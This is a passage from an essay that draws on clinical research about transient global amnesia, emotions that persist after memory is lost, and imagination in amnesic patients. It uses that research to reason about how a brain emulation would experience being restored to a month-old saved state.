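Most estimates of the length of an attack are around five or six hours. In *What does transient global amnesia really mean?*, Quinette, Guillery-Girard and colleagues (2006) reviewed the earlier literature and added 142 patients of their own. Those patients' attacks lasted 5.6 hours on average, and only three were over within an hour. Sander and colleagues give an average of six to eight hours and a maximum of 24. Huang (2025), in *Transient Global Amnesia*, gives a mean of six hours, with most attacks lasting between two and 12. *Factors determining recurrence in transient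 global amnesia*, which covers 93 patients, gives a median of 4.5 hours.

Short attacks may be more common than doctors used to think. *Time trends, frequency, characteristics and prognosis of short‐duration transient global amnesia* compares patients in Oxfordshire in 1977–1987 with others in 2002–2018. Attacks of under an hour made up 8.8% of the earlier group and 32% of the later one. The figure was 11.8% in an Italian register covering the same years as the later group, so the rise in Oxfordshire may be due more to which patients reached a clinic there than to a change in the disorder.

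Sander and colleagues estimate that there are three to eight new cases of transient global amnesia per 100,000 people a year, and three-quarters of patients are between 50 and 70. In *Clinical features and prognosis of transient global amnesia in Israel*, Gindes, Kimiagar and colleagues (2024) found a slightly lower rate at one Israeli hospital, 2.52 per 100,000, rising to 6.96 among people over 50. Sander and colleagues report that between 12% and 27% of patients have at least one more attack, while Gindes and colleagues found 11.5%.

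*Syndromes of transient amnesia* (Hodges and Warlow, 1990) proposed the strict criteria that doctors still use to diagnose transient global amnesia. Of its 153 patients with sudden amnesia, 114 met the criteria, and they did very well apart from about 7% who later developed epilepsy. The criteria require that somebody witnessed the attack, so almost every diagnosed patient knows a person who can describe the missing hours. Those hours were usually few, and the patient probably spent them being looked after. An emulation missing the whole of March would have much more to ask about.

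### Why are patients anxious during an attack?

A team at Caen University Hospital in France measured how patients felt as well as what they remembered. Between 2005 and 2007 it tested 17 people during an attack and 18 others in what it called the peri-acute phase. These 18 were within a day of the start of their attack and still had memory problems, but they had stopped repeating questions and knew the date again. The team compared both groups with 26 healthy people of similar age and education.

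Patients tested during the attack averaged 59.3 out of 80 on a questionnaire about present anxiety, compared with 44.7 for healthy people. Their mood was also lower, with a score of 23.9 on a 56-point scale, compared with 10.8 for the healthy group. Relaxed people average about 12 on this scale and worried people about 19. Peri-acute patients scored in between on both measures and did not differ reliably from the healthy group or from patients tested during the attack. Fewer than two-thirds of the patients completed the anxiety questionnaire.

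In *Disruption in normal correlational patterns of metabolic networks in the limbic circuit*, Segobin and colleagues (2023) also found raised anxiety. Their ten patients averaged 54.8, against 31.67 for healthy people. Among nine of the ten, those who remembered less were more anxious. Two who could freely recall only one of 16 items scored 69 and 76 for anxiety, two who recalled nine scored 42 and 46, and the other five fell in between, in order. But the tenth patient also recalled one item and scored only 38, so a person can have severe memory loss during an attack without being especially anxious.

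The Caen team found a similar link with low mood. It gave patients 30 words to learn and tested their recognition five minutes later. Patients with lower mood tended to do worse, with correlations of about −0.4 for pleasant, unpleasant and neutral words. These moderate correlations do not establish the direction of cause.

The team thinks low mood made learning worse, because gloomy thoughts use up attention. Depressed people without amnesia also tend to do worse on memory tests. But failing memory could equally cause the low mood, since it is frightening not to know how you got somewhere. Or one disturbance in the brain could produce both, as other researchers have sometimes found reduced activity during attacks in the amygdala and frontal regions as well as in the hippocampus. Some of the link may also only reflect how far each patient had got through the attack, because the team calculated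 the correlation across all 35 patients together (one lacked a mood score), and those tested mid-attack had both the lowest mood and the worst memory.

A smaller study supports the idea that emotion affects memory. In *How psychopathological factors affect both the onset of and recovery from transient global amnesia*, Noël, Quinette and colleagues (2007) tested nine patients the day after an attack. The four with high anxiety or depression scores still had trouble telling unpleasant words they had studied from ones they hadn't, while the other five did about as well as healthy people. But four patients is a very small group, and the most anxious patients may also have had the most severe attacks.

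Some of the anxiety may have begun before the amnesia. Quinette and colleagues found that in women an attack was often associated with an upsetting event and a history of anxiety, while in men it more often followed physical exertion. Someone who has had a shock that morning has a reason to be anxious besides the memory loss.

None of these explanations predicts that a restored emulation would feel the anxiety that patients feel during an attack. Patients may be frightened because they can't retain an explanation of what is happening, but the emulation can. A disturbance in the amygdala or hippocampus may frighten them, but a full restore doesn't cause one. If low mood impairs learning, an emulation that took the news badly might absorb the details less well for a while, but so would any upset person.

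Sander and colleagues attribute some of the patients' perplexity to the retrograde loss, because patients cannot reconstruct the hours or days before the attack. This could carry over to an emulation, which could not reconstruct March either. But patients are perplexed while they have both the gap and the failing memory. The perplexity goes once their memory recovers, even though they still have the gap.

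### How do people feel about the gap later?

We know very little about whether people mind the hours they lose to transient global amnesia. Sander and colleagues report that some patients feel impaired and irritated for several days, and that patients and relatives find a further attack dramatic although it is harmless. *Factors determining recurrence in transient global amnesia* describes telephone interviews in which researchers asked former patients about new attacks and worsening memory. The answers would not show whether people minded the lost hours. In 2008 the Caen team called for a follow-up study of how an attack affects everyday life.

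The closest evidence comes from *Influence of patients’ emotional state on the recovery processes* (Noël, Quinette and colleagues, 2011). The researchers gave patients the same anxiety and mood scales four months and one year after an attack. The table lists their averages below those from the Caen team's earlier study. Higher scores mean more anxiety or lower mood.

| When tested | Anxiety, patients | Anxiety, healthy people | Low mood, patients | Low mood, healthy people |
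|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the attack | 59.3 | 44.7 | 23.9 | 10.8 |
| Within a day of onset | 51.4 | 44.7 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Four months later | 46.6 | 44.7 | 13 | 10.8 |
| One year later | 51.8 | 44.6 | 14 | 8.8 |

At four months the patients were close to normal. At one year they were somewhat more anxious and lower in mood than healthy people, which is odd if the attack is over and their memory has recovered. But the comparison included only nine or ten patients and ten healthy people, and the differences are of borderline statistical significance (a simple t-test gives p-values of about 0.05 for anxiety and 0.03 for mood). The patients also scored about the same as healthy people on questionnaires about general anxiety and depression, and their mood score of 14 is closer to the "relaxed" average than to the "worried" one.

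If the difference at one year is real, the missing hours are only one possible cause. Patients may fear another attack or have felt nervous about returning to be tested. Noël and colleagues also say they cannot be sure that the harmful effect of patients' emotional state on their thinking is specific to this disorder. The questionnaires measure how anxious or low people feel, so someone could score normally on all of them and still be bothered by the gap in their memory.

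The 2021 study *Self-awareness in Transient Global Amnesia* covers 27 patients who completed questionnaires about self-awareness, which is roughly how much a person's attention is turned on themselves. Their self-awareness varied between the attack, the recovery and a later follow-up. Patients whose attack had a physical trigger also differed beforehand in how aware they were of their own image. An attack therefore seems to change how people attend to themselves as well as what they remember. But anxiety changes over the same stages, and anxious people may well watch themselves more closely, so we can't attribute the change to memory loss alone.

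The absence of complaints in this literature is weak evidence that people don't mind a gap in memory. Doctors follow these patients mainly to see whether they develop epilepsy, strokes or dementia, and a patient who has just heard that none of these is likely may feel ungrateful complaining about a lost afternoon.

### The emulation on 31 March

If the operator restored the emulation without telling it, the emulation would carry on from its thoughts of 1 March and believe that was still the date. It would be wrong but not confused. OpenMind, the company in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, relies on this when it lets Emma believe she has just returned from a holiday. The emulation would become confused when it noticed something that did not fit its memories, such as a reply to a message it did not remember sending or a warm greeting from a colleague it did not recognise.

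If the operator does speak, they can correct the emulation's main mistake in one sentence, by telling it that the date is 31 March, that it has been running all month, and that it has been returned to its state on 1 March. The emulation could understand this as well as the patients understand what their families tell them, but unlike them, it would still remember it ten minutes later. It might have many questions, but it would remember the answers too.

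Smaller mistakes would take longer to clear up, because a person holds many separate beliefs about the present. The emulation might accept that it was 31 March and still set off for a meeting that took place on 4 March, or ask about a colleague's broken arm that had already healed. People who come home after a month without news make similar mistakes, which are embarrassing and sometimes expensive, but each one needs correcting only once.

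Amnesia after drinking or taking sedatives gives some support for this. Huang describes a harmless form in which people forget the time when they were intoxicated, and often some time before it, but are not confused once the drug has worn off. Like the carousing drinker in Hanson's comparison, they have a gap in their past without the perplexity of an attack. But the drinker knows about the drink, while an emulation that nobody had told about the rollback would have no such explanation and could be puzzled until someone told it.

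An emulation could still repeat its questions, though in a way no patient has experienced. Suppose the operator restores it to its 1 March state ten times and greets it identically each time. If a sealed emulation is deterministic, as Kent assumes, it would reply in the same words every time, provided the random numbers were also the same. To the operator this would look very much like an attack of transient global amnesia. The emulation would be clear-headed in each conversation, but could not tell from its own memory that there had been more than one.

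### What could still disorient it?

A faulty restore is the most serious possibility, because it could cause the same memory failure that makes an attack so confusing. If the operator's copy were damaged, or the program loaded only some of the saved values, the emulation might be unable to form new memories. It might ask about the date every few minutes, as patients do. A simple check would be the bedside test that Sander and colleagues recommend, in which the doctor gives the patient a few words to remember. An emulation that could repeat the words after ten minutes, and remembered who had asked, would have passed the most important part. But the operator would need to compare the result with how the emulation did on 1 March, since a perfect restore also brings back any forgetfulness it had then.

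The timing of the save matters too. An emulation saved in the middle of a sentence would resume in the middle of that sentence, perhaps speaking to someone who left the room a month ago. Its train of thought would continue without a break while its surroundings changed in an instant. This is almost the reverse of what Wearing experienced, since his surroundings stayed the same while he felt that he had only just woken. The emulation might find the change unpleasant, but the feeling should pass once somebody explained what had happened. Saving the emulation when it was rested and alone would avoid most of the problem, and Shulman's operators would already prefer rested states because they are more productive. An emulation saved while half asleep or panicking would be restored in that state.

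The emulation might also be confused because its surroundings had changed. The operator may have moved it to a new virtual office or given it a different simulated body. We would need to tell this confusion apart from a fault. *Dizziness and spatial disorientation in patients with transient global amnesia* describes a similar problem in 63 patients, whose doctors recorded whether they had lost their way in familiar places for reasons that forgetting alone could not explain. Getting lost in an office redesigned in March would be a reasonable mistake, but if the office was exactly as it had been on 1 March, the operator should suspect a fault in the restore.

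## What is left of the erased period?

An emulation that knew the date and could remember an explanation might still be troubled by March if some effect of the month had survived inside it. Many amnesic patients forget an upsetting event but go on feeling upset, or avoid somebody who hurt them without knowing why. So a patient's unease may come from something that happened during the memory gap. A fully restored emulation could be upset at having lost March, but nothing that happened in March could be upsetting it directly.

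### Feelings that outlast a film

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, tested whether a feeling can outlast the memory of what caused it. They compared five people with severe amnesia from damage to both hippocampi with five healthy people. Each participant watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and about 20 minutes of happy ones on another. The sad clips included a funeral from *Steel Magnolias*, and the happy ones included practical jokes from a home-video show, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. The patients cried at the sad clips and laughed at the happy ones.

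The researchers tested participants' memory five to ten minutes after the films ended. The patients recalled an average of five details from the sad films and four from the happy ones, compared with 29 and 35 for the healthy group. Participants also rated their feelings half an hour before the films and then up to five, 10 to 20, and 20 to 30 minutes afterwards, according to NEJM Clinician. By the last two ratings, the patients had forgotten most or all of what they had seen.

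All five patients still felt the emotion. Their happiness lasted about as long as healthy people's, but their sadness lasted longer. In two patients the sadness did not fade, according to a University of Iowa announcement carried by Medical Xpress in 2010. One woman, Am1, cried for several minutes during the sad films and afterwards could not remember any details of them. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that she was still sad well over half an hour later.

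Five patients is a small group, but amnesia gives this experiment an advantage. A healthy person may report sadness after 25 minutes because they are still thinking about the funeral, or remember their earlier answers and want to be consistent, but Am1 could do neither. The main limit is that the researchers stopped measuring after about half an hour, so nobody knows how long the feelings lasted.

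Another patient, Am2, suggested why sadness might last longer than happiness. She said she simply accepts good feelings, but "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why". Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the patients stayed sad because they could not find the cause, and they warn that erasing painful memories might prolong distress. Merel Kindt, who has run her own experiments on fear memories, told National Geographic that the researchers could easily have tested this by telling patients why they were sad. Because they didn't, the explanation rests heavily on one patient's account of her own feelings.

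Feinstein and Tranel later ran a similar experiment on a much more common kind of memory loss. *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) compared 17 people with probable Alzheimer's disease with 17 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. Ten patients had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia, according to a summary by the Danish dementia centre (Videnscenter for Demens, *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*). Participants watched eight clips for each mood, lasting about 18 minutes in all. They took a memory test about five minutes later, and rated their feelings once before the films and three times after.

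The patients remembered very little, but their sadness stayed above its starting level, in some cases for half an hour or more. Four could not recall any fact about the films. All four were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad 30 minutes later.

Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues also found that the less people remembered, the longer they stayed sad. They propose a loop in which unexplained sadness makes someone look for its cause, and the failed search keeps their attention on the sadness. But the correlation is modest. Neuroskeptic's *The Memory Fades, The Emotion Remains* gives it as −0.37, which would account for about 14% of the variation between people. The correlation also pools the patients with the healthy group. Alzheimer's disease might prolong sadness for reasons unrelated to forgetting, which would produce the same correlation.

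Other experiments have also found feelings without recall. *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* (2018) extends the finding to anger and fear, which amnesic patients still felt 30 minutes after events they recalled poorly. In *Hooked on a Feeling* (Reschke-Hernandez, Belfi and colleagues, 2020), 20 people with Alzheimer's disease and 19 healthy people listened to familiar sad or happy music, and their feelings lasted up to 20 minutes.

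Half an hour is short compared with a month, though. If an illness erased someone's memory of March, a bad mood from 12 March would probably have lifted by the end of the month anyway. For the forgotten time to affect the patient weeks later, it must have left something more durable than a mood.

### Fear and trust without recall

Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, retell an anecdote about the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède. Early in the twentieth century, he pricked an amnesic woman with a pin hidden in his hand as he shook hers. She forgot the incident, but the next time he held out his hand, she would not take it and could not say what had made her wary.

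Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1995) found the same split under controlled conditions. They showed three patients a series of coloured slides and sounded a loud horn after slides of one colour. Healthy people soon begin to sweat slightly at the sight of that colour. A patient with damage to the hippocampus did so too, but could not say which colour came before the horn. A patient with damage to the amygdala could name the colour but did not sweat when it appeared. The third patient, who had both kinds of damage, neither sweated nor could name the colour. So a person can learn to fear something without learning any fact about it.

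Patients can also learn to like people. Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio (1993) worked with a man known as Boswell, whose amnesia was so severe that he could not learn to recognise anyone new. Over several days, one member of staff was always kind to him, another was unpleasant and a third was neutral. Boswell later recognised none of them in photographs. But when the researchers asked him whom he would go to for a treat, he picked the kind one far more often than he would have by guessing.

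Boswell had lost his amygdala as well as his hippocampus, so his liking must have depended on a different part of the brain from the fear in Bechara's experiment. This complicates a partial restore, because deleting an emulation's memories of events in March would not delete the fears it learned that month, and finding those fears would not show the operator where its learned likings were stored.

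Something like Boswell's preference may develop over much longer periods. *Observations on Working Psychoanalytically with a Profoundly Amnesic Patient* (Moore, Salas and colleagues, 2017) describes JL, a 38-year-old man with amnesia after his brain was starved of oxygen. He had 72 weekly sessions with a psychotherapist. In the early sessions he did not remember the therapist's name or the way to the room, and he never mentioned previous sessions. Over the course of the treatment, he went from rejecting the therapist to making full use of their time together. This is weaker evidence than Boswell's choices, because the therapist was judging a relationship he was part of, and nobody knows how JL would have behaved with a stranger on the same day.

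Still, these cases suggest that a patient who lost their memories of March could be tense around one colleague and at ease with another without knowing why. Friends might think the memory loss had made the patient moody, when the tension came from something the first colleague did in March.

### Trauma that the victim cannot remember

If a forgotten pinprick can make someone wary, a forgotten car crash might cause post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting condition in which people relive a terrible event, avoid reminders of it and stay on guard. Researchers tested this on 120 people admitted to Rambam Medical Center in Israel with mild head injuries, nine in ten of them from traffic accidents. Within a day of the injury, each person rated how well they remembered nine aspects of the event, including where it happened and what they heard. From these ratings, the researchers classed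 55 people as remembering the event and 65 as not remembering it.

Six months later, 13 of the 55 who remembered had PTSD (24%), compared with four of the 65 who did not (6%). The two groups differed mainly in how often they relived the event, with no reliable difference in avoidance or in being on guard. This is roughly what we would expect if people cannot have flashbacks to a crash they have forgotten but can still be left jumpy by it, although the study could have missed a real difference.

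The four people who developed PTSD without remembering the event are the most relevant to rollback. The researchers suggest that the amygdala may have stored a fear the patients were unaware of, but there are more ordinary possibilities. The researchers used a memory scale from 1 (no memory) to 4 (good memory) and set the cutoff at 2.1, so they may have counted someone with a few fragments as having no memory. Patients rated their own memories, so the scale measured confidence, not accuracy. Patients also usually remember the hospital and their injuries, which can be frightening enough to cause PTSD.

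The protective effect of forgetting is also less certain than it looks from the raw numbers. After the researchers allowed for other risk factors, such as previous psychiatric illness, people who remembered had about 2.2 times the odds of PTSD, but the margin of error ran from 1.0 (no effect) to 10.1. *Memory of the traumatic event is associated with increased risk* (2005), a retrospective study of 120 people with mild brain injury, also reports that PTSD was less common among people with no memory of the event but still occurred.

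However, *Post-traumatic stress disorder vs traumatic brain injury* (Bryant, 2011) reviews growing evidence that a mild brain injury can raise the risk of PTSD. Both findings could be true, because a blow to the head may lower the risk by removing the memory of the crash and also raise it by leaving the brain worse at controlling fear.

Suppose an emulation had been through something dreadful on 12 March. A full restore would remove the memory and any fear the amygdala had stored, without causing injury. If forgetting protects crash victims, a full restore should protect an emulation at least as well, because the protection would not depend on which kinds of memory were lost. This inference rests on a definition and a fairly shaky clinical result, but it does favour rollback. A separate risk is that the emulation might later be horrified to learn what had happened to it.

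### Where the gap begins

Retrograde amnesia rarely has a sharp boundary. Older memories tend to survive better than recent ones, a pattern neurologists call a temporal gradient. Some patients who cannot form new memories of events describe their distant past in as much detail as healthy people do. On one theory, a memory depends on the hippocampus only until other parts of the brain can support it. On a rival theory, people always need the hippocampus to relive an event vividly, and old memories survive better because people have recalled them more often. Patients may also keep isolated memories from the lost period, such as one scene from a holiday they have otherwise forgotten.

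Patients may not know where their gap begins, either. JL told his therapist that he remembered everything up to about two years ago, then changed it to three. *Like a rolling stone* (Moore and Turnbull, 2022) describes another patient, GA, who could not form lasting memories of events after surgery at 19. Seven years later, when asked his age, he answered 18 or 19.

After a full restore, the emulation's memories would end exactly at the moment of the save, and the last ones would also be the freshest. People who lose consciousness after a blow to the head often forget the minutes before it, probably because the brain had not finished storing them. A saved state would include this half-finished storage, which would continue after the restart. An emulation saved on 1 March would therefore remember that day's breakfast as this morning's.

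A patient with islands of memory can ask a relative where a surviving scene belongs, and some people find this comforting. Others are bothered for years by a fragment they can't place. Without islands, the emulation would have no fragments to help it piece together the erased period, and none to be bothered by.

### Memories that may still be there

Some lost memories may still be in the brain but inaccessible. Markowitsch lists "mnestic block syndrome" among the names for memory loss without brain damage, and "block" implies that the patient still has the memory. The young businessman in Kikuchi's study recovered most of his lost memories, so those can't have been destroyed.

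Tomás Ryan and colleagues (2015) showed something similar in mice. They engineered the animals so that light could later switch on whichever cells in part of the hippocampus had been active during learning. They gave the mice mild electric shocks in a box, then injected some of them with a drug that stops cells making the proteins needed for lasting changes in their connections. Back in the box, the drugged mice froze much less than the others, as if they had forgotten the shocks. But when the researchers put the mice in a different box and used light to switch on the cells that had been active during learning, the drugged mice froze too.

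The drug had prevented the connections from growing stronger, but the labelled cells were still linked in a pattern formed during learning. Ryan and colleagues concluded that this pattern could hold the memory. In later work from the same laboratory, Dheeraj Roy and colleagues (2017) increased the number of contact points on the labelled cells of amnesic mice, and the mice then froze in the original box without light stimulation.

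Nobody knows how much of human amnesia works like this. Freezing shows that a mouse is afraid, which is much less than remembering an afternoon. And if a surgeon has removed the cells that held a memory, neither light nor anything else can bring it back. But the possibility makes it sensible for some patients to look at photographs and revisit old places in the hope that something comes back.

A fully restored emulation would have no reason to hope that its lost memories would return. Its connections, including which cells are linked to which, would be those of 1 March, so it would hold no memory of 12 March for a photograph to jog. If it heard colleagues talk about that day and began to "remember" it, it would have imagined the memory from their accounts, as healthy people sometimes do with stories about their childhood. The emulation could know this in advance, whereas a patient usually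 can't tell whether a returning memory is genuine.

### What a full restore puts back

Suppose the emulation argued with a colleague on 12 March. Its simulated body released stress hormones, and its mood was low for a day. Connections in its amygdala changed, so that the colleague's voice now alarms it, and it formed a habit of taking the long way to the kitchen to avoid him. The operator's restore would return all of this to how it was on 1 March.

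The film studies' findings do not apply to a full restore. Am1's sadness outlasted her memory because the two depended partly on different things in her brain or body, and only her memory failed. A full restore would remove both. The researchers' warning that erasing memories could prolong distress therefore applies to rollback only if the restore is incomplete.

However, a full restore would also remove what the emulation had gained. A wariness she could not explain protected Claparède's patient from the pin. If a colleague had cheated the emulation in March, the restored emulation would trust him as it had before, and he could repeat the trick after every restore. A patient with dense amnesia might instead start to feel uncomfortable around him.

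A reset would also erase comforts that can survive amnesia. Boswell still preferred the person who had been kind to him, and JL kept a working relationship that took many months to build. An emulation that made a close friend in March and was then reset to 1 March would meet that friend as a stranger. If a therapist had spent the month helping it overcome a fear of flying, the fear would return at its earlier strength.

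The same applies to grief. GA's mother died shortly after his operation, and he attended her funeral but doesn't remember it. He told his therapist that when he wakes up he does not think of her as gone, and that at home he almost goes to ask whether she would like a cup of tea. He also said this had happened for so long that he was, in one way, used to it. If he was right, he had adjusted somewhat through years of such mornings, even though he remembered few of them. An emulation bereaved in February would have begun to adjust during March, but a full restore would return it to the first days of its loss, however many times it was repeated.

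A full restore leaves less of the erased period than amnesia does. H.M. could improve at a skill he did not remember practising, and most amnesic patients keep something from the time they forget.

### How traces could return

An operator might prefer a partial restore because it would save useful learning. But if the operator removed only an emulation's memories of events, the emulation would be in much the same position as the patients who watched the films. It could be miserable on 31 March without knowing it had been miserable since the 12th.

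The experiments support this prediction for about half an hour, and the evidence on learned fear and liking supports it for longer. Whether the misery would last unusually long depends on why amnesic patients stay sad. Kindt wanted to see one explanation tested, that they can't find out what made them sad. If that is right, an operator could help by telling the emulation, "You are sad because of an argument on 12 March." Am1 would have forgotten the sentence within minutes, but the emulation would remember it and could stop searching for a cause. If patients stay sad for some other reason, such as damage to whatever normally calms people down, an emulation's sadness should fade at the usual rate whether or not anybody explained it.

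A partial restore could also leave the memory and remove the feeling. Kindt taught volunteers to fear pictures of spiders by pairing the pictures with electric shocks. Volunteers who took the drug propranolol still expected a shock when they saw the spider but no longer feared it. An emulation in this condition would know that its colleague had cheated it but might still lend him money.

An operator could accidentally restore only part of an emulation. If the saved state included the brain model but not the simulated body, the emulation would have its brain from 1 March and its body from 31 March. It might feel its heart pounding and its shoulders aching without knowing why. A raised hormone level would probably settle within hours, but an injury to the simulated body would not. An operator who tried to remove memories by weakening connections, as the drug did in Ryan's mice, might leave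 a pattern from which a later adjustment could recover them.

Even after a perfect full restore, traces of March might survive outside the emulation. The operator might have saved another state on 15 March. A copy started from it would remember the first half of the month and could describe it to the restored emulation, which would then know about those two weeks secondhand. The operator could also have kept a complete log of everything that reached the emulation. If sealed emulations are deterministic, as Kent assumes, the operator could use this log and the 1 March state to rerun the whole month and recreate every memory and feeling. An operator who wanted to erase March for good would therefore have to delete the log too. Recovering the month from the log would mean making some copy of the emulation live through it again, including whatever was painful.

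Other people's memories would be the hardest traces to remove. The colleague from the argument might be cold on 1 April, and the friend made in March might be hurt when the emulation did not recognise her. The colleague's behaviour could make the emulation wary of him within a day. This wariness might look like a trace that survived the reset, but the emulation would have learned it afterwards.

### Is it a leftover feeling or a new one?

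An obvious objection is that the emulation would probably have feelings about learning that it had lost a month. If it is as distressed as an amnesic patient, it hardly seems to matter that its amygdala is back to normal.

GA's case shows that the distress could be as bad. His grief for his mother was a response to the fact of her death and did not depend on a mood left over from the funeral. Moore and Turnbull write that he was overcome when he spoke about her death, almost as though he were hearing of it for the first time. Even after a full restore, an emulation that heard that its mother had died on 12 March would grieve in the same way.

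We can tell a leftover feeling from a new one because they have different causes. In the film studies, each patient watched sad clips on one day and happy ones on another. They forgot both, but their mood afterwards still depended on which they had seen, so the feeling was left over from the forgotten clips. Suppose two copies of the emulation start from the same saved state on 1 March, and one has a dreadful month while the other has a dull one. On 31 March the operator restores both to that state and tells them about the rollback in the same words. After a complete restore, they should react identically, given the same surroundings and random numbers. If the copy that had the dreadful month is more upset, the restore was incomplete.

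Doctors can't run this test on a patient, which is why it is so hard to tell what causes a patient's distress. The film studies are also of limited use for understanding a full restore, because they show what happens when a feeling survives without its memory, while a fully restored emulation would be reacting to information about the erased period. Its reaction would depend on what the operator told it and how, and would change if it learned more.

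The emulation itself could make this mistake if it heard about the rollback, felt dread, and took the dread as a sign that something terrible had happened in March. Amnesic patients would sometimes be right to reason this way, and so would an emulation after a partial restore. After a full restore, the dread could only come from the news or from whatever the emulation was already feeling on 1 March, so it would feel the same even if the month had been pleasant. To know how far to trust its unease, the emulation would need to know whether the operator had carried out a full or partial restore.

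## What can an intact mind do with the news that an amnesic patient cannot?

An emulation that wanted to know whether its unease was left over from March would have to ask the operator what kind of restore it had undergone, compare the answer with the records, and remember the result. People with severe amnesia can't do this without help. A full restore returns the brain model of 1 March, so an emulation that could follow up bad news before the save could still do so after the restore. It could remember the news, check it, imagine what might have happened in March and plan for another rollback. These abilities need not make the news easier to take, because the emulation could imagine frightening answers as well as look for reassuring ones.

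### Remembering the news and checking it

Amnesic patients may hear an important fact many times without remembering it. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks after a friend's father and has to be reminded that the man died last year. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes a man who kept introducing his wife as his fiancée after they married in 1933, and a young woman who, after a whiplash injury, could retain new information for only one to four hours. If someone had told her at breakfast that she was missing a month, she could have discussed it sensibly all morning but would have forgotten it by evening, whereas the emulation would still know the next day.

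Patients can often reason well from what is in front of them. The man who forgot his wedding explained that it must be Sunday because he was wearing a suit, and Kikuchi's young businessman worked out his name from an identity card. Neither inference needed any memory of the day before. But to find out why an operator erased a month of its memories, an emulation would need several clues, probably gathered on different days, and would have to remember what it had concluded from one when it found the next.

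Suppose the emulation considers two explanations for the rollback. It may have been routine, or the operator may have wanted to conceal something that happened in March. The emulation starts by giving 90% to a routine reset and 10% to concealment. It then asks for the March logs and learns that they are missing. It thinks logs go missing after 30% of routine resets, because operators clear out old files, and after 90% of concealments. (All these numbers are invented.)

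In 100 such cases, 90 would be routine resets, and the logs would be missing in 27 of them. Ten would be concealments, and the logs would be missing in nine. So the logs would be missing in 36 cases, nine of them concealments. An emulation that learns its logs are missing should therefore raise its probability of concealment from 10% to 25%.

A routine reset is still three times as likely as concealment, though a frightened emulation might treat the missing logs as proof. If the logs had been complete, its belief in concealment should have fallen to about 1.6%, because only one of the 64 cases with complete logs would be a concealment. This assumes that the operator can't forge logs. An operator who could forge them would leave them missing less often when concealing something, so complete logs would be less reassuring. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, OpenMind frequently makes Emma believe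 that she has escaped into the real world when she is still in a test, so she would have little reason to trust any log the company showed her.

Suppose that the next day a colleague changes the subject when the emulation asks about March, and that this too is three times as likely if there was a concealment. The emulation's belief should rise from 25% to 50%. A patient with dense amnesia would have forgotten the first clue by the time the second arrived, so each clue would take them from 10% to 25%. They would reach 50% only if they had written the first clue down and trusted the note. The emulation could still go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If the colleague was evasive only because he knew the logs were gone and didn't want to guess, his behaviour adds no evidence beyond the missing logs.

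### Can people with amnesia imagine events?

The emulation would probably also picture what might have happened in March. It is less clear whether amnesic patients can do this. When asked in 1992 what he thought he would do the next day, H.M. answered "whatever is beneficial". Endel Tulving asked K.C. the same question, then asked how his mind felt while trying to answer. K.C. said "Blank, I guess" and compared it to being sent to find a chair in an empty room. But both men had damage well beyond the hippocampus.

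Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, ran the first systematic test. They studied five amnesic men whose brain damage appeared confined to both hippocampi, and ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. They asked each man to imagine ten scenes and describe them in as much detail as he could. Seven were settings such as a beach, a pub or a castle, and three were possible events in his own future, such as something he might do next weekend. The patients had a printed card to remind them of the scene, and the examiner kept checking that they had not forgotten the task.

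The researchers scored the richness of the descriptions out of 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. The patients mentioned half as many thoughts, feelings and actions, and they tended to report separate images where the healthy men saw a whole scene. But they found the task no harder than the healthy men did, and felt just as strongly that they were there. One of the five patients, P01, did as well as his matched controls. The main scorer knew which descriptions came from patients, which could have biased the results. A second scorer, who didn't know, gave similar marks to a sample of descriptions from two participants.

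Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010), in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, reached the opposite result and found no deficit in imagining the future. They asked five patients with damage to both hippocampi, and one with much larger damage to the same region, to describe episodes from their remote and recent past and to imagine plausible ones in the near future.

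The two groups may have tested different kinds of patient. In *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) object that the patients in one study that found no deficit, apparently Squire's, had only mild memory problems and were not really amnesic. They also report that seven new patients with hippocampal damage produced the same fragmented scenes as Hassabis's. Maguire worked on the Hassabis study, so she isn't neutral, but the objection is reasonable. If a patient's memory is nearly normal, we learn little about amnesia from finding that their imagination is normal too.

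The objection doesn't account for all the contrary evidence. According to *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions*, patients did as well as healthy people on four tests of mental imagery, although they had trouble remembering the materials afterwards. Some people with undoubted amnesia can also imagine whole scenes. P01 had lost half the volume of both hippocampi. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) looked for someone like him and found Jon, who has been amnesic since early in life and has lost a similar amount of tissue. Jon could imagine scenes too.

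*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* describes another example, H.C., a young woman whose hippocampi were damaged in her first week of life. Davidson and colleagues note that she does well when the prompt describes a situation but poorly when it is a single word, so some of the disagreement between studies may come from how much help the researchers gave. Mullally and Maguire suspect that people like Jon and H.C. work out a description with some effort from what they know about the world, without really picturing anything.

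Later work mostly treats the deficit as real. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, reports that patients with hippocampal damage could not vividly picture their future, but cites two studies that found otherwise. *Compromised future thinking* (Rayner, Antoniou and colleagues, 2022) tested a larger group, 37 adults with epilepsy in one temporal lobe and 31 healthy adults, and the patients did worse. But this kind of epilepsy often affects language as well as memory, so the result can't be attributed to the hippocampus. Many adults who lose most of their hippocampal function probably do have trouble picturing whole scenes, though some clearly don't.

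### Knowing about time without picturing it

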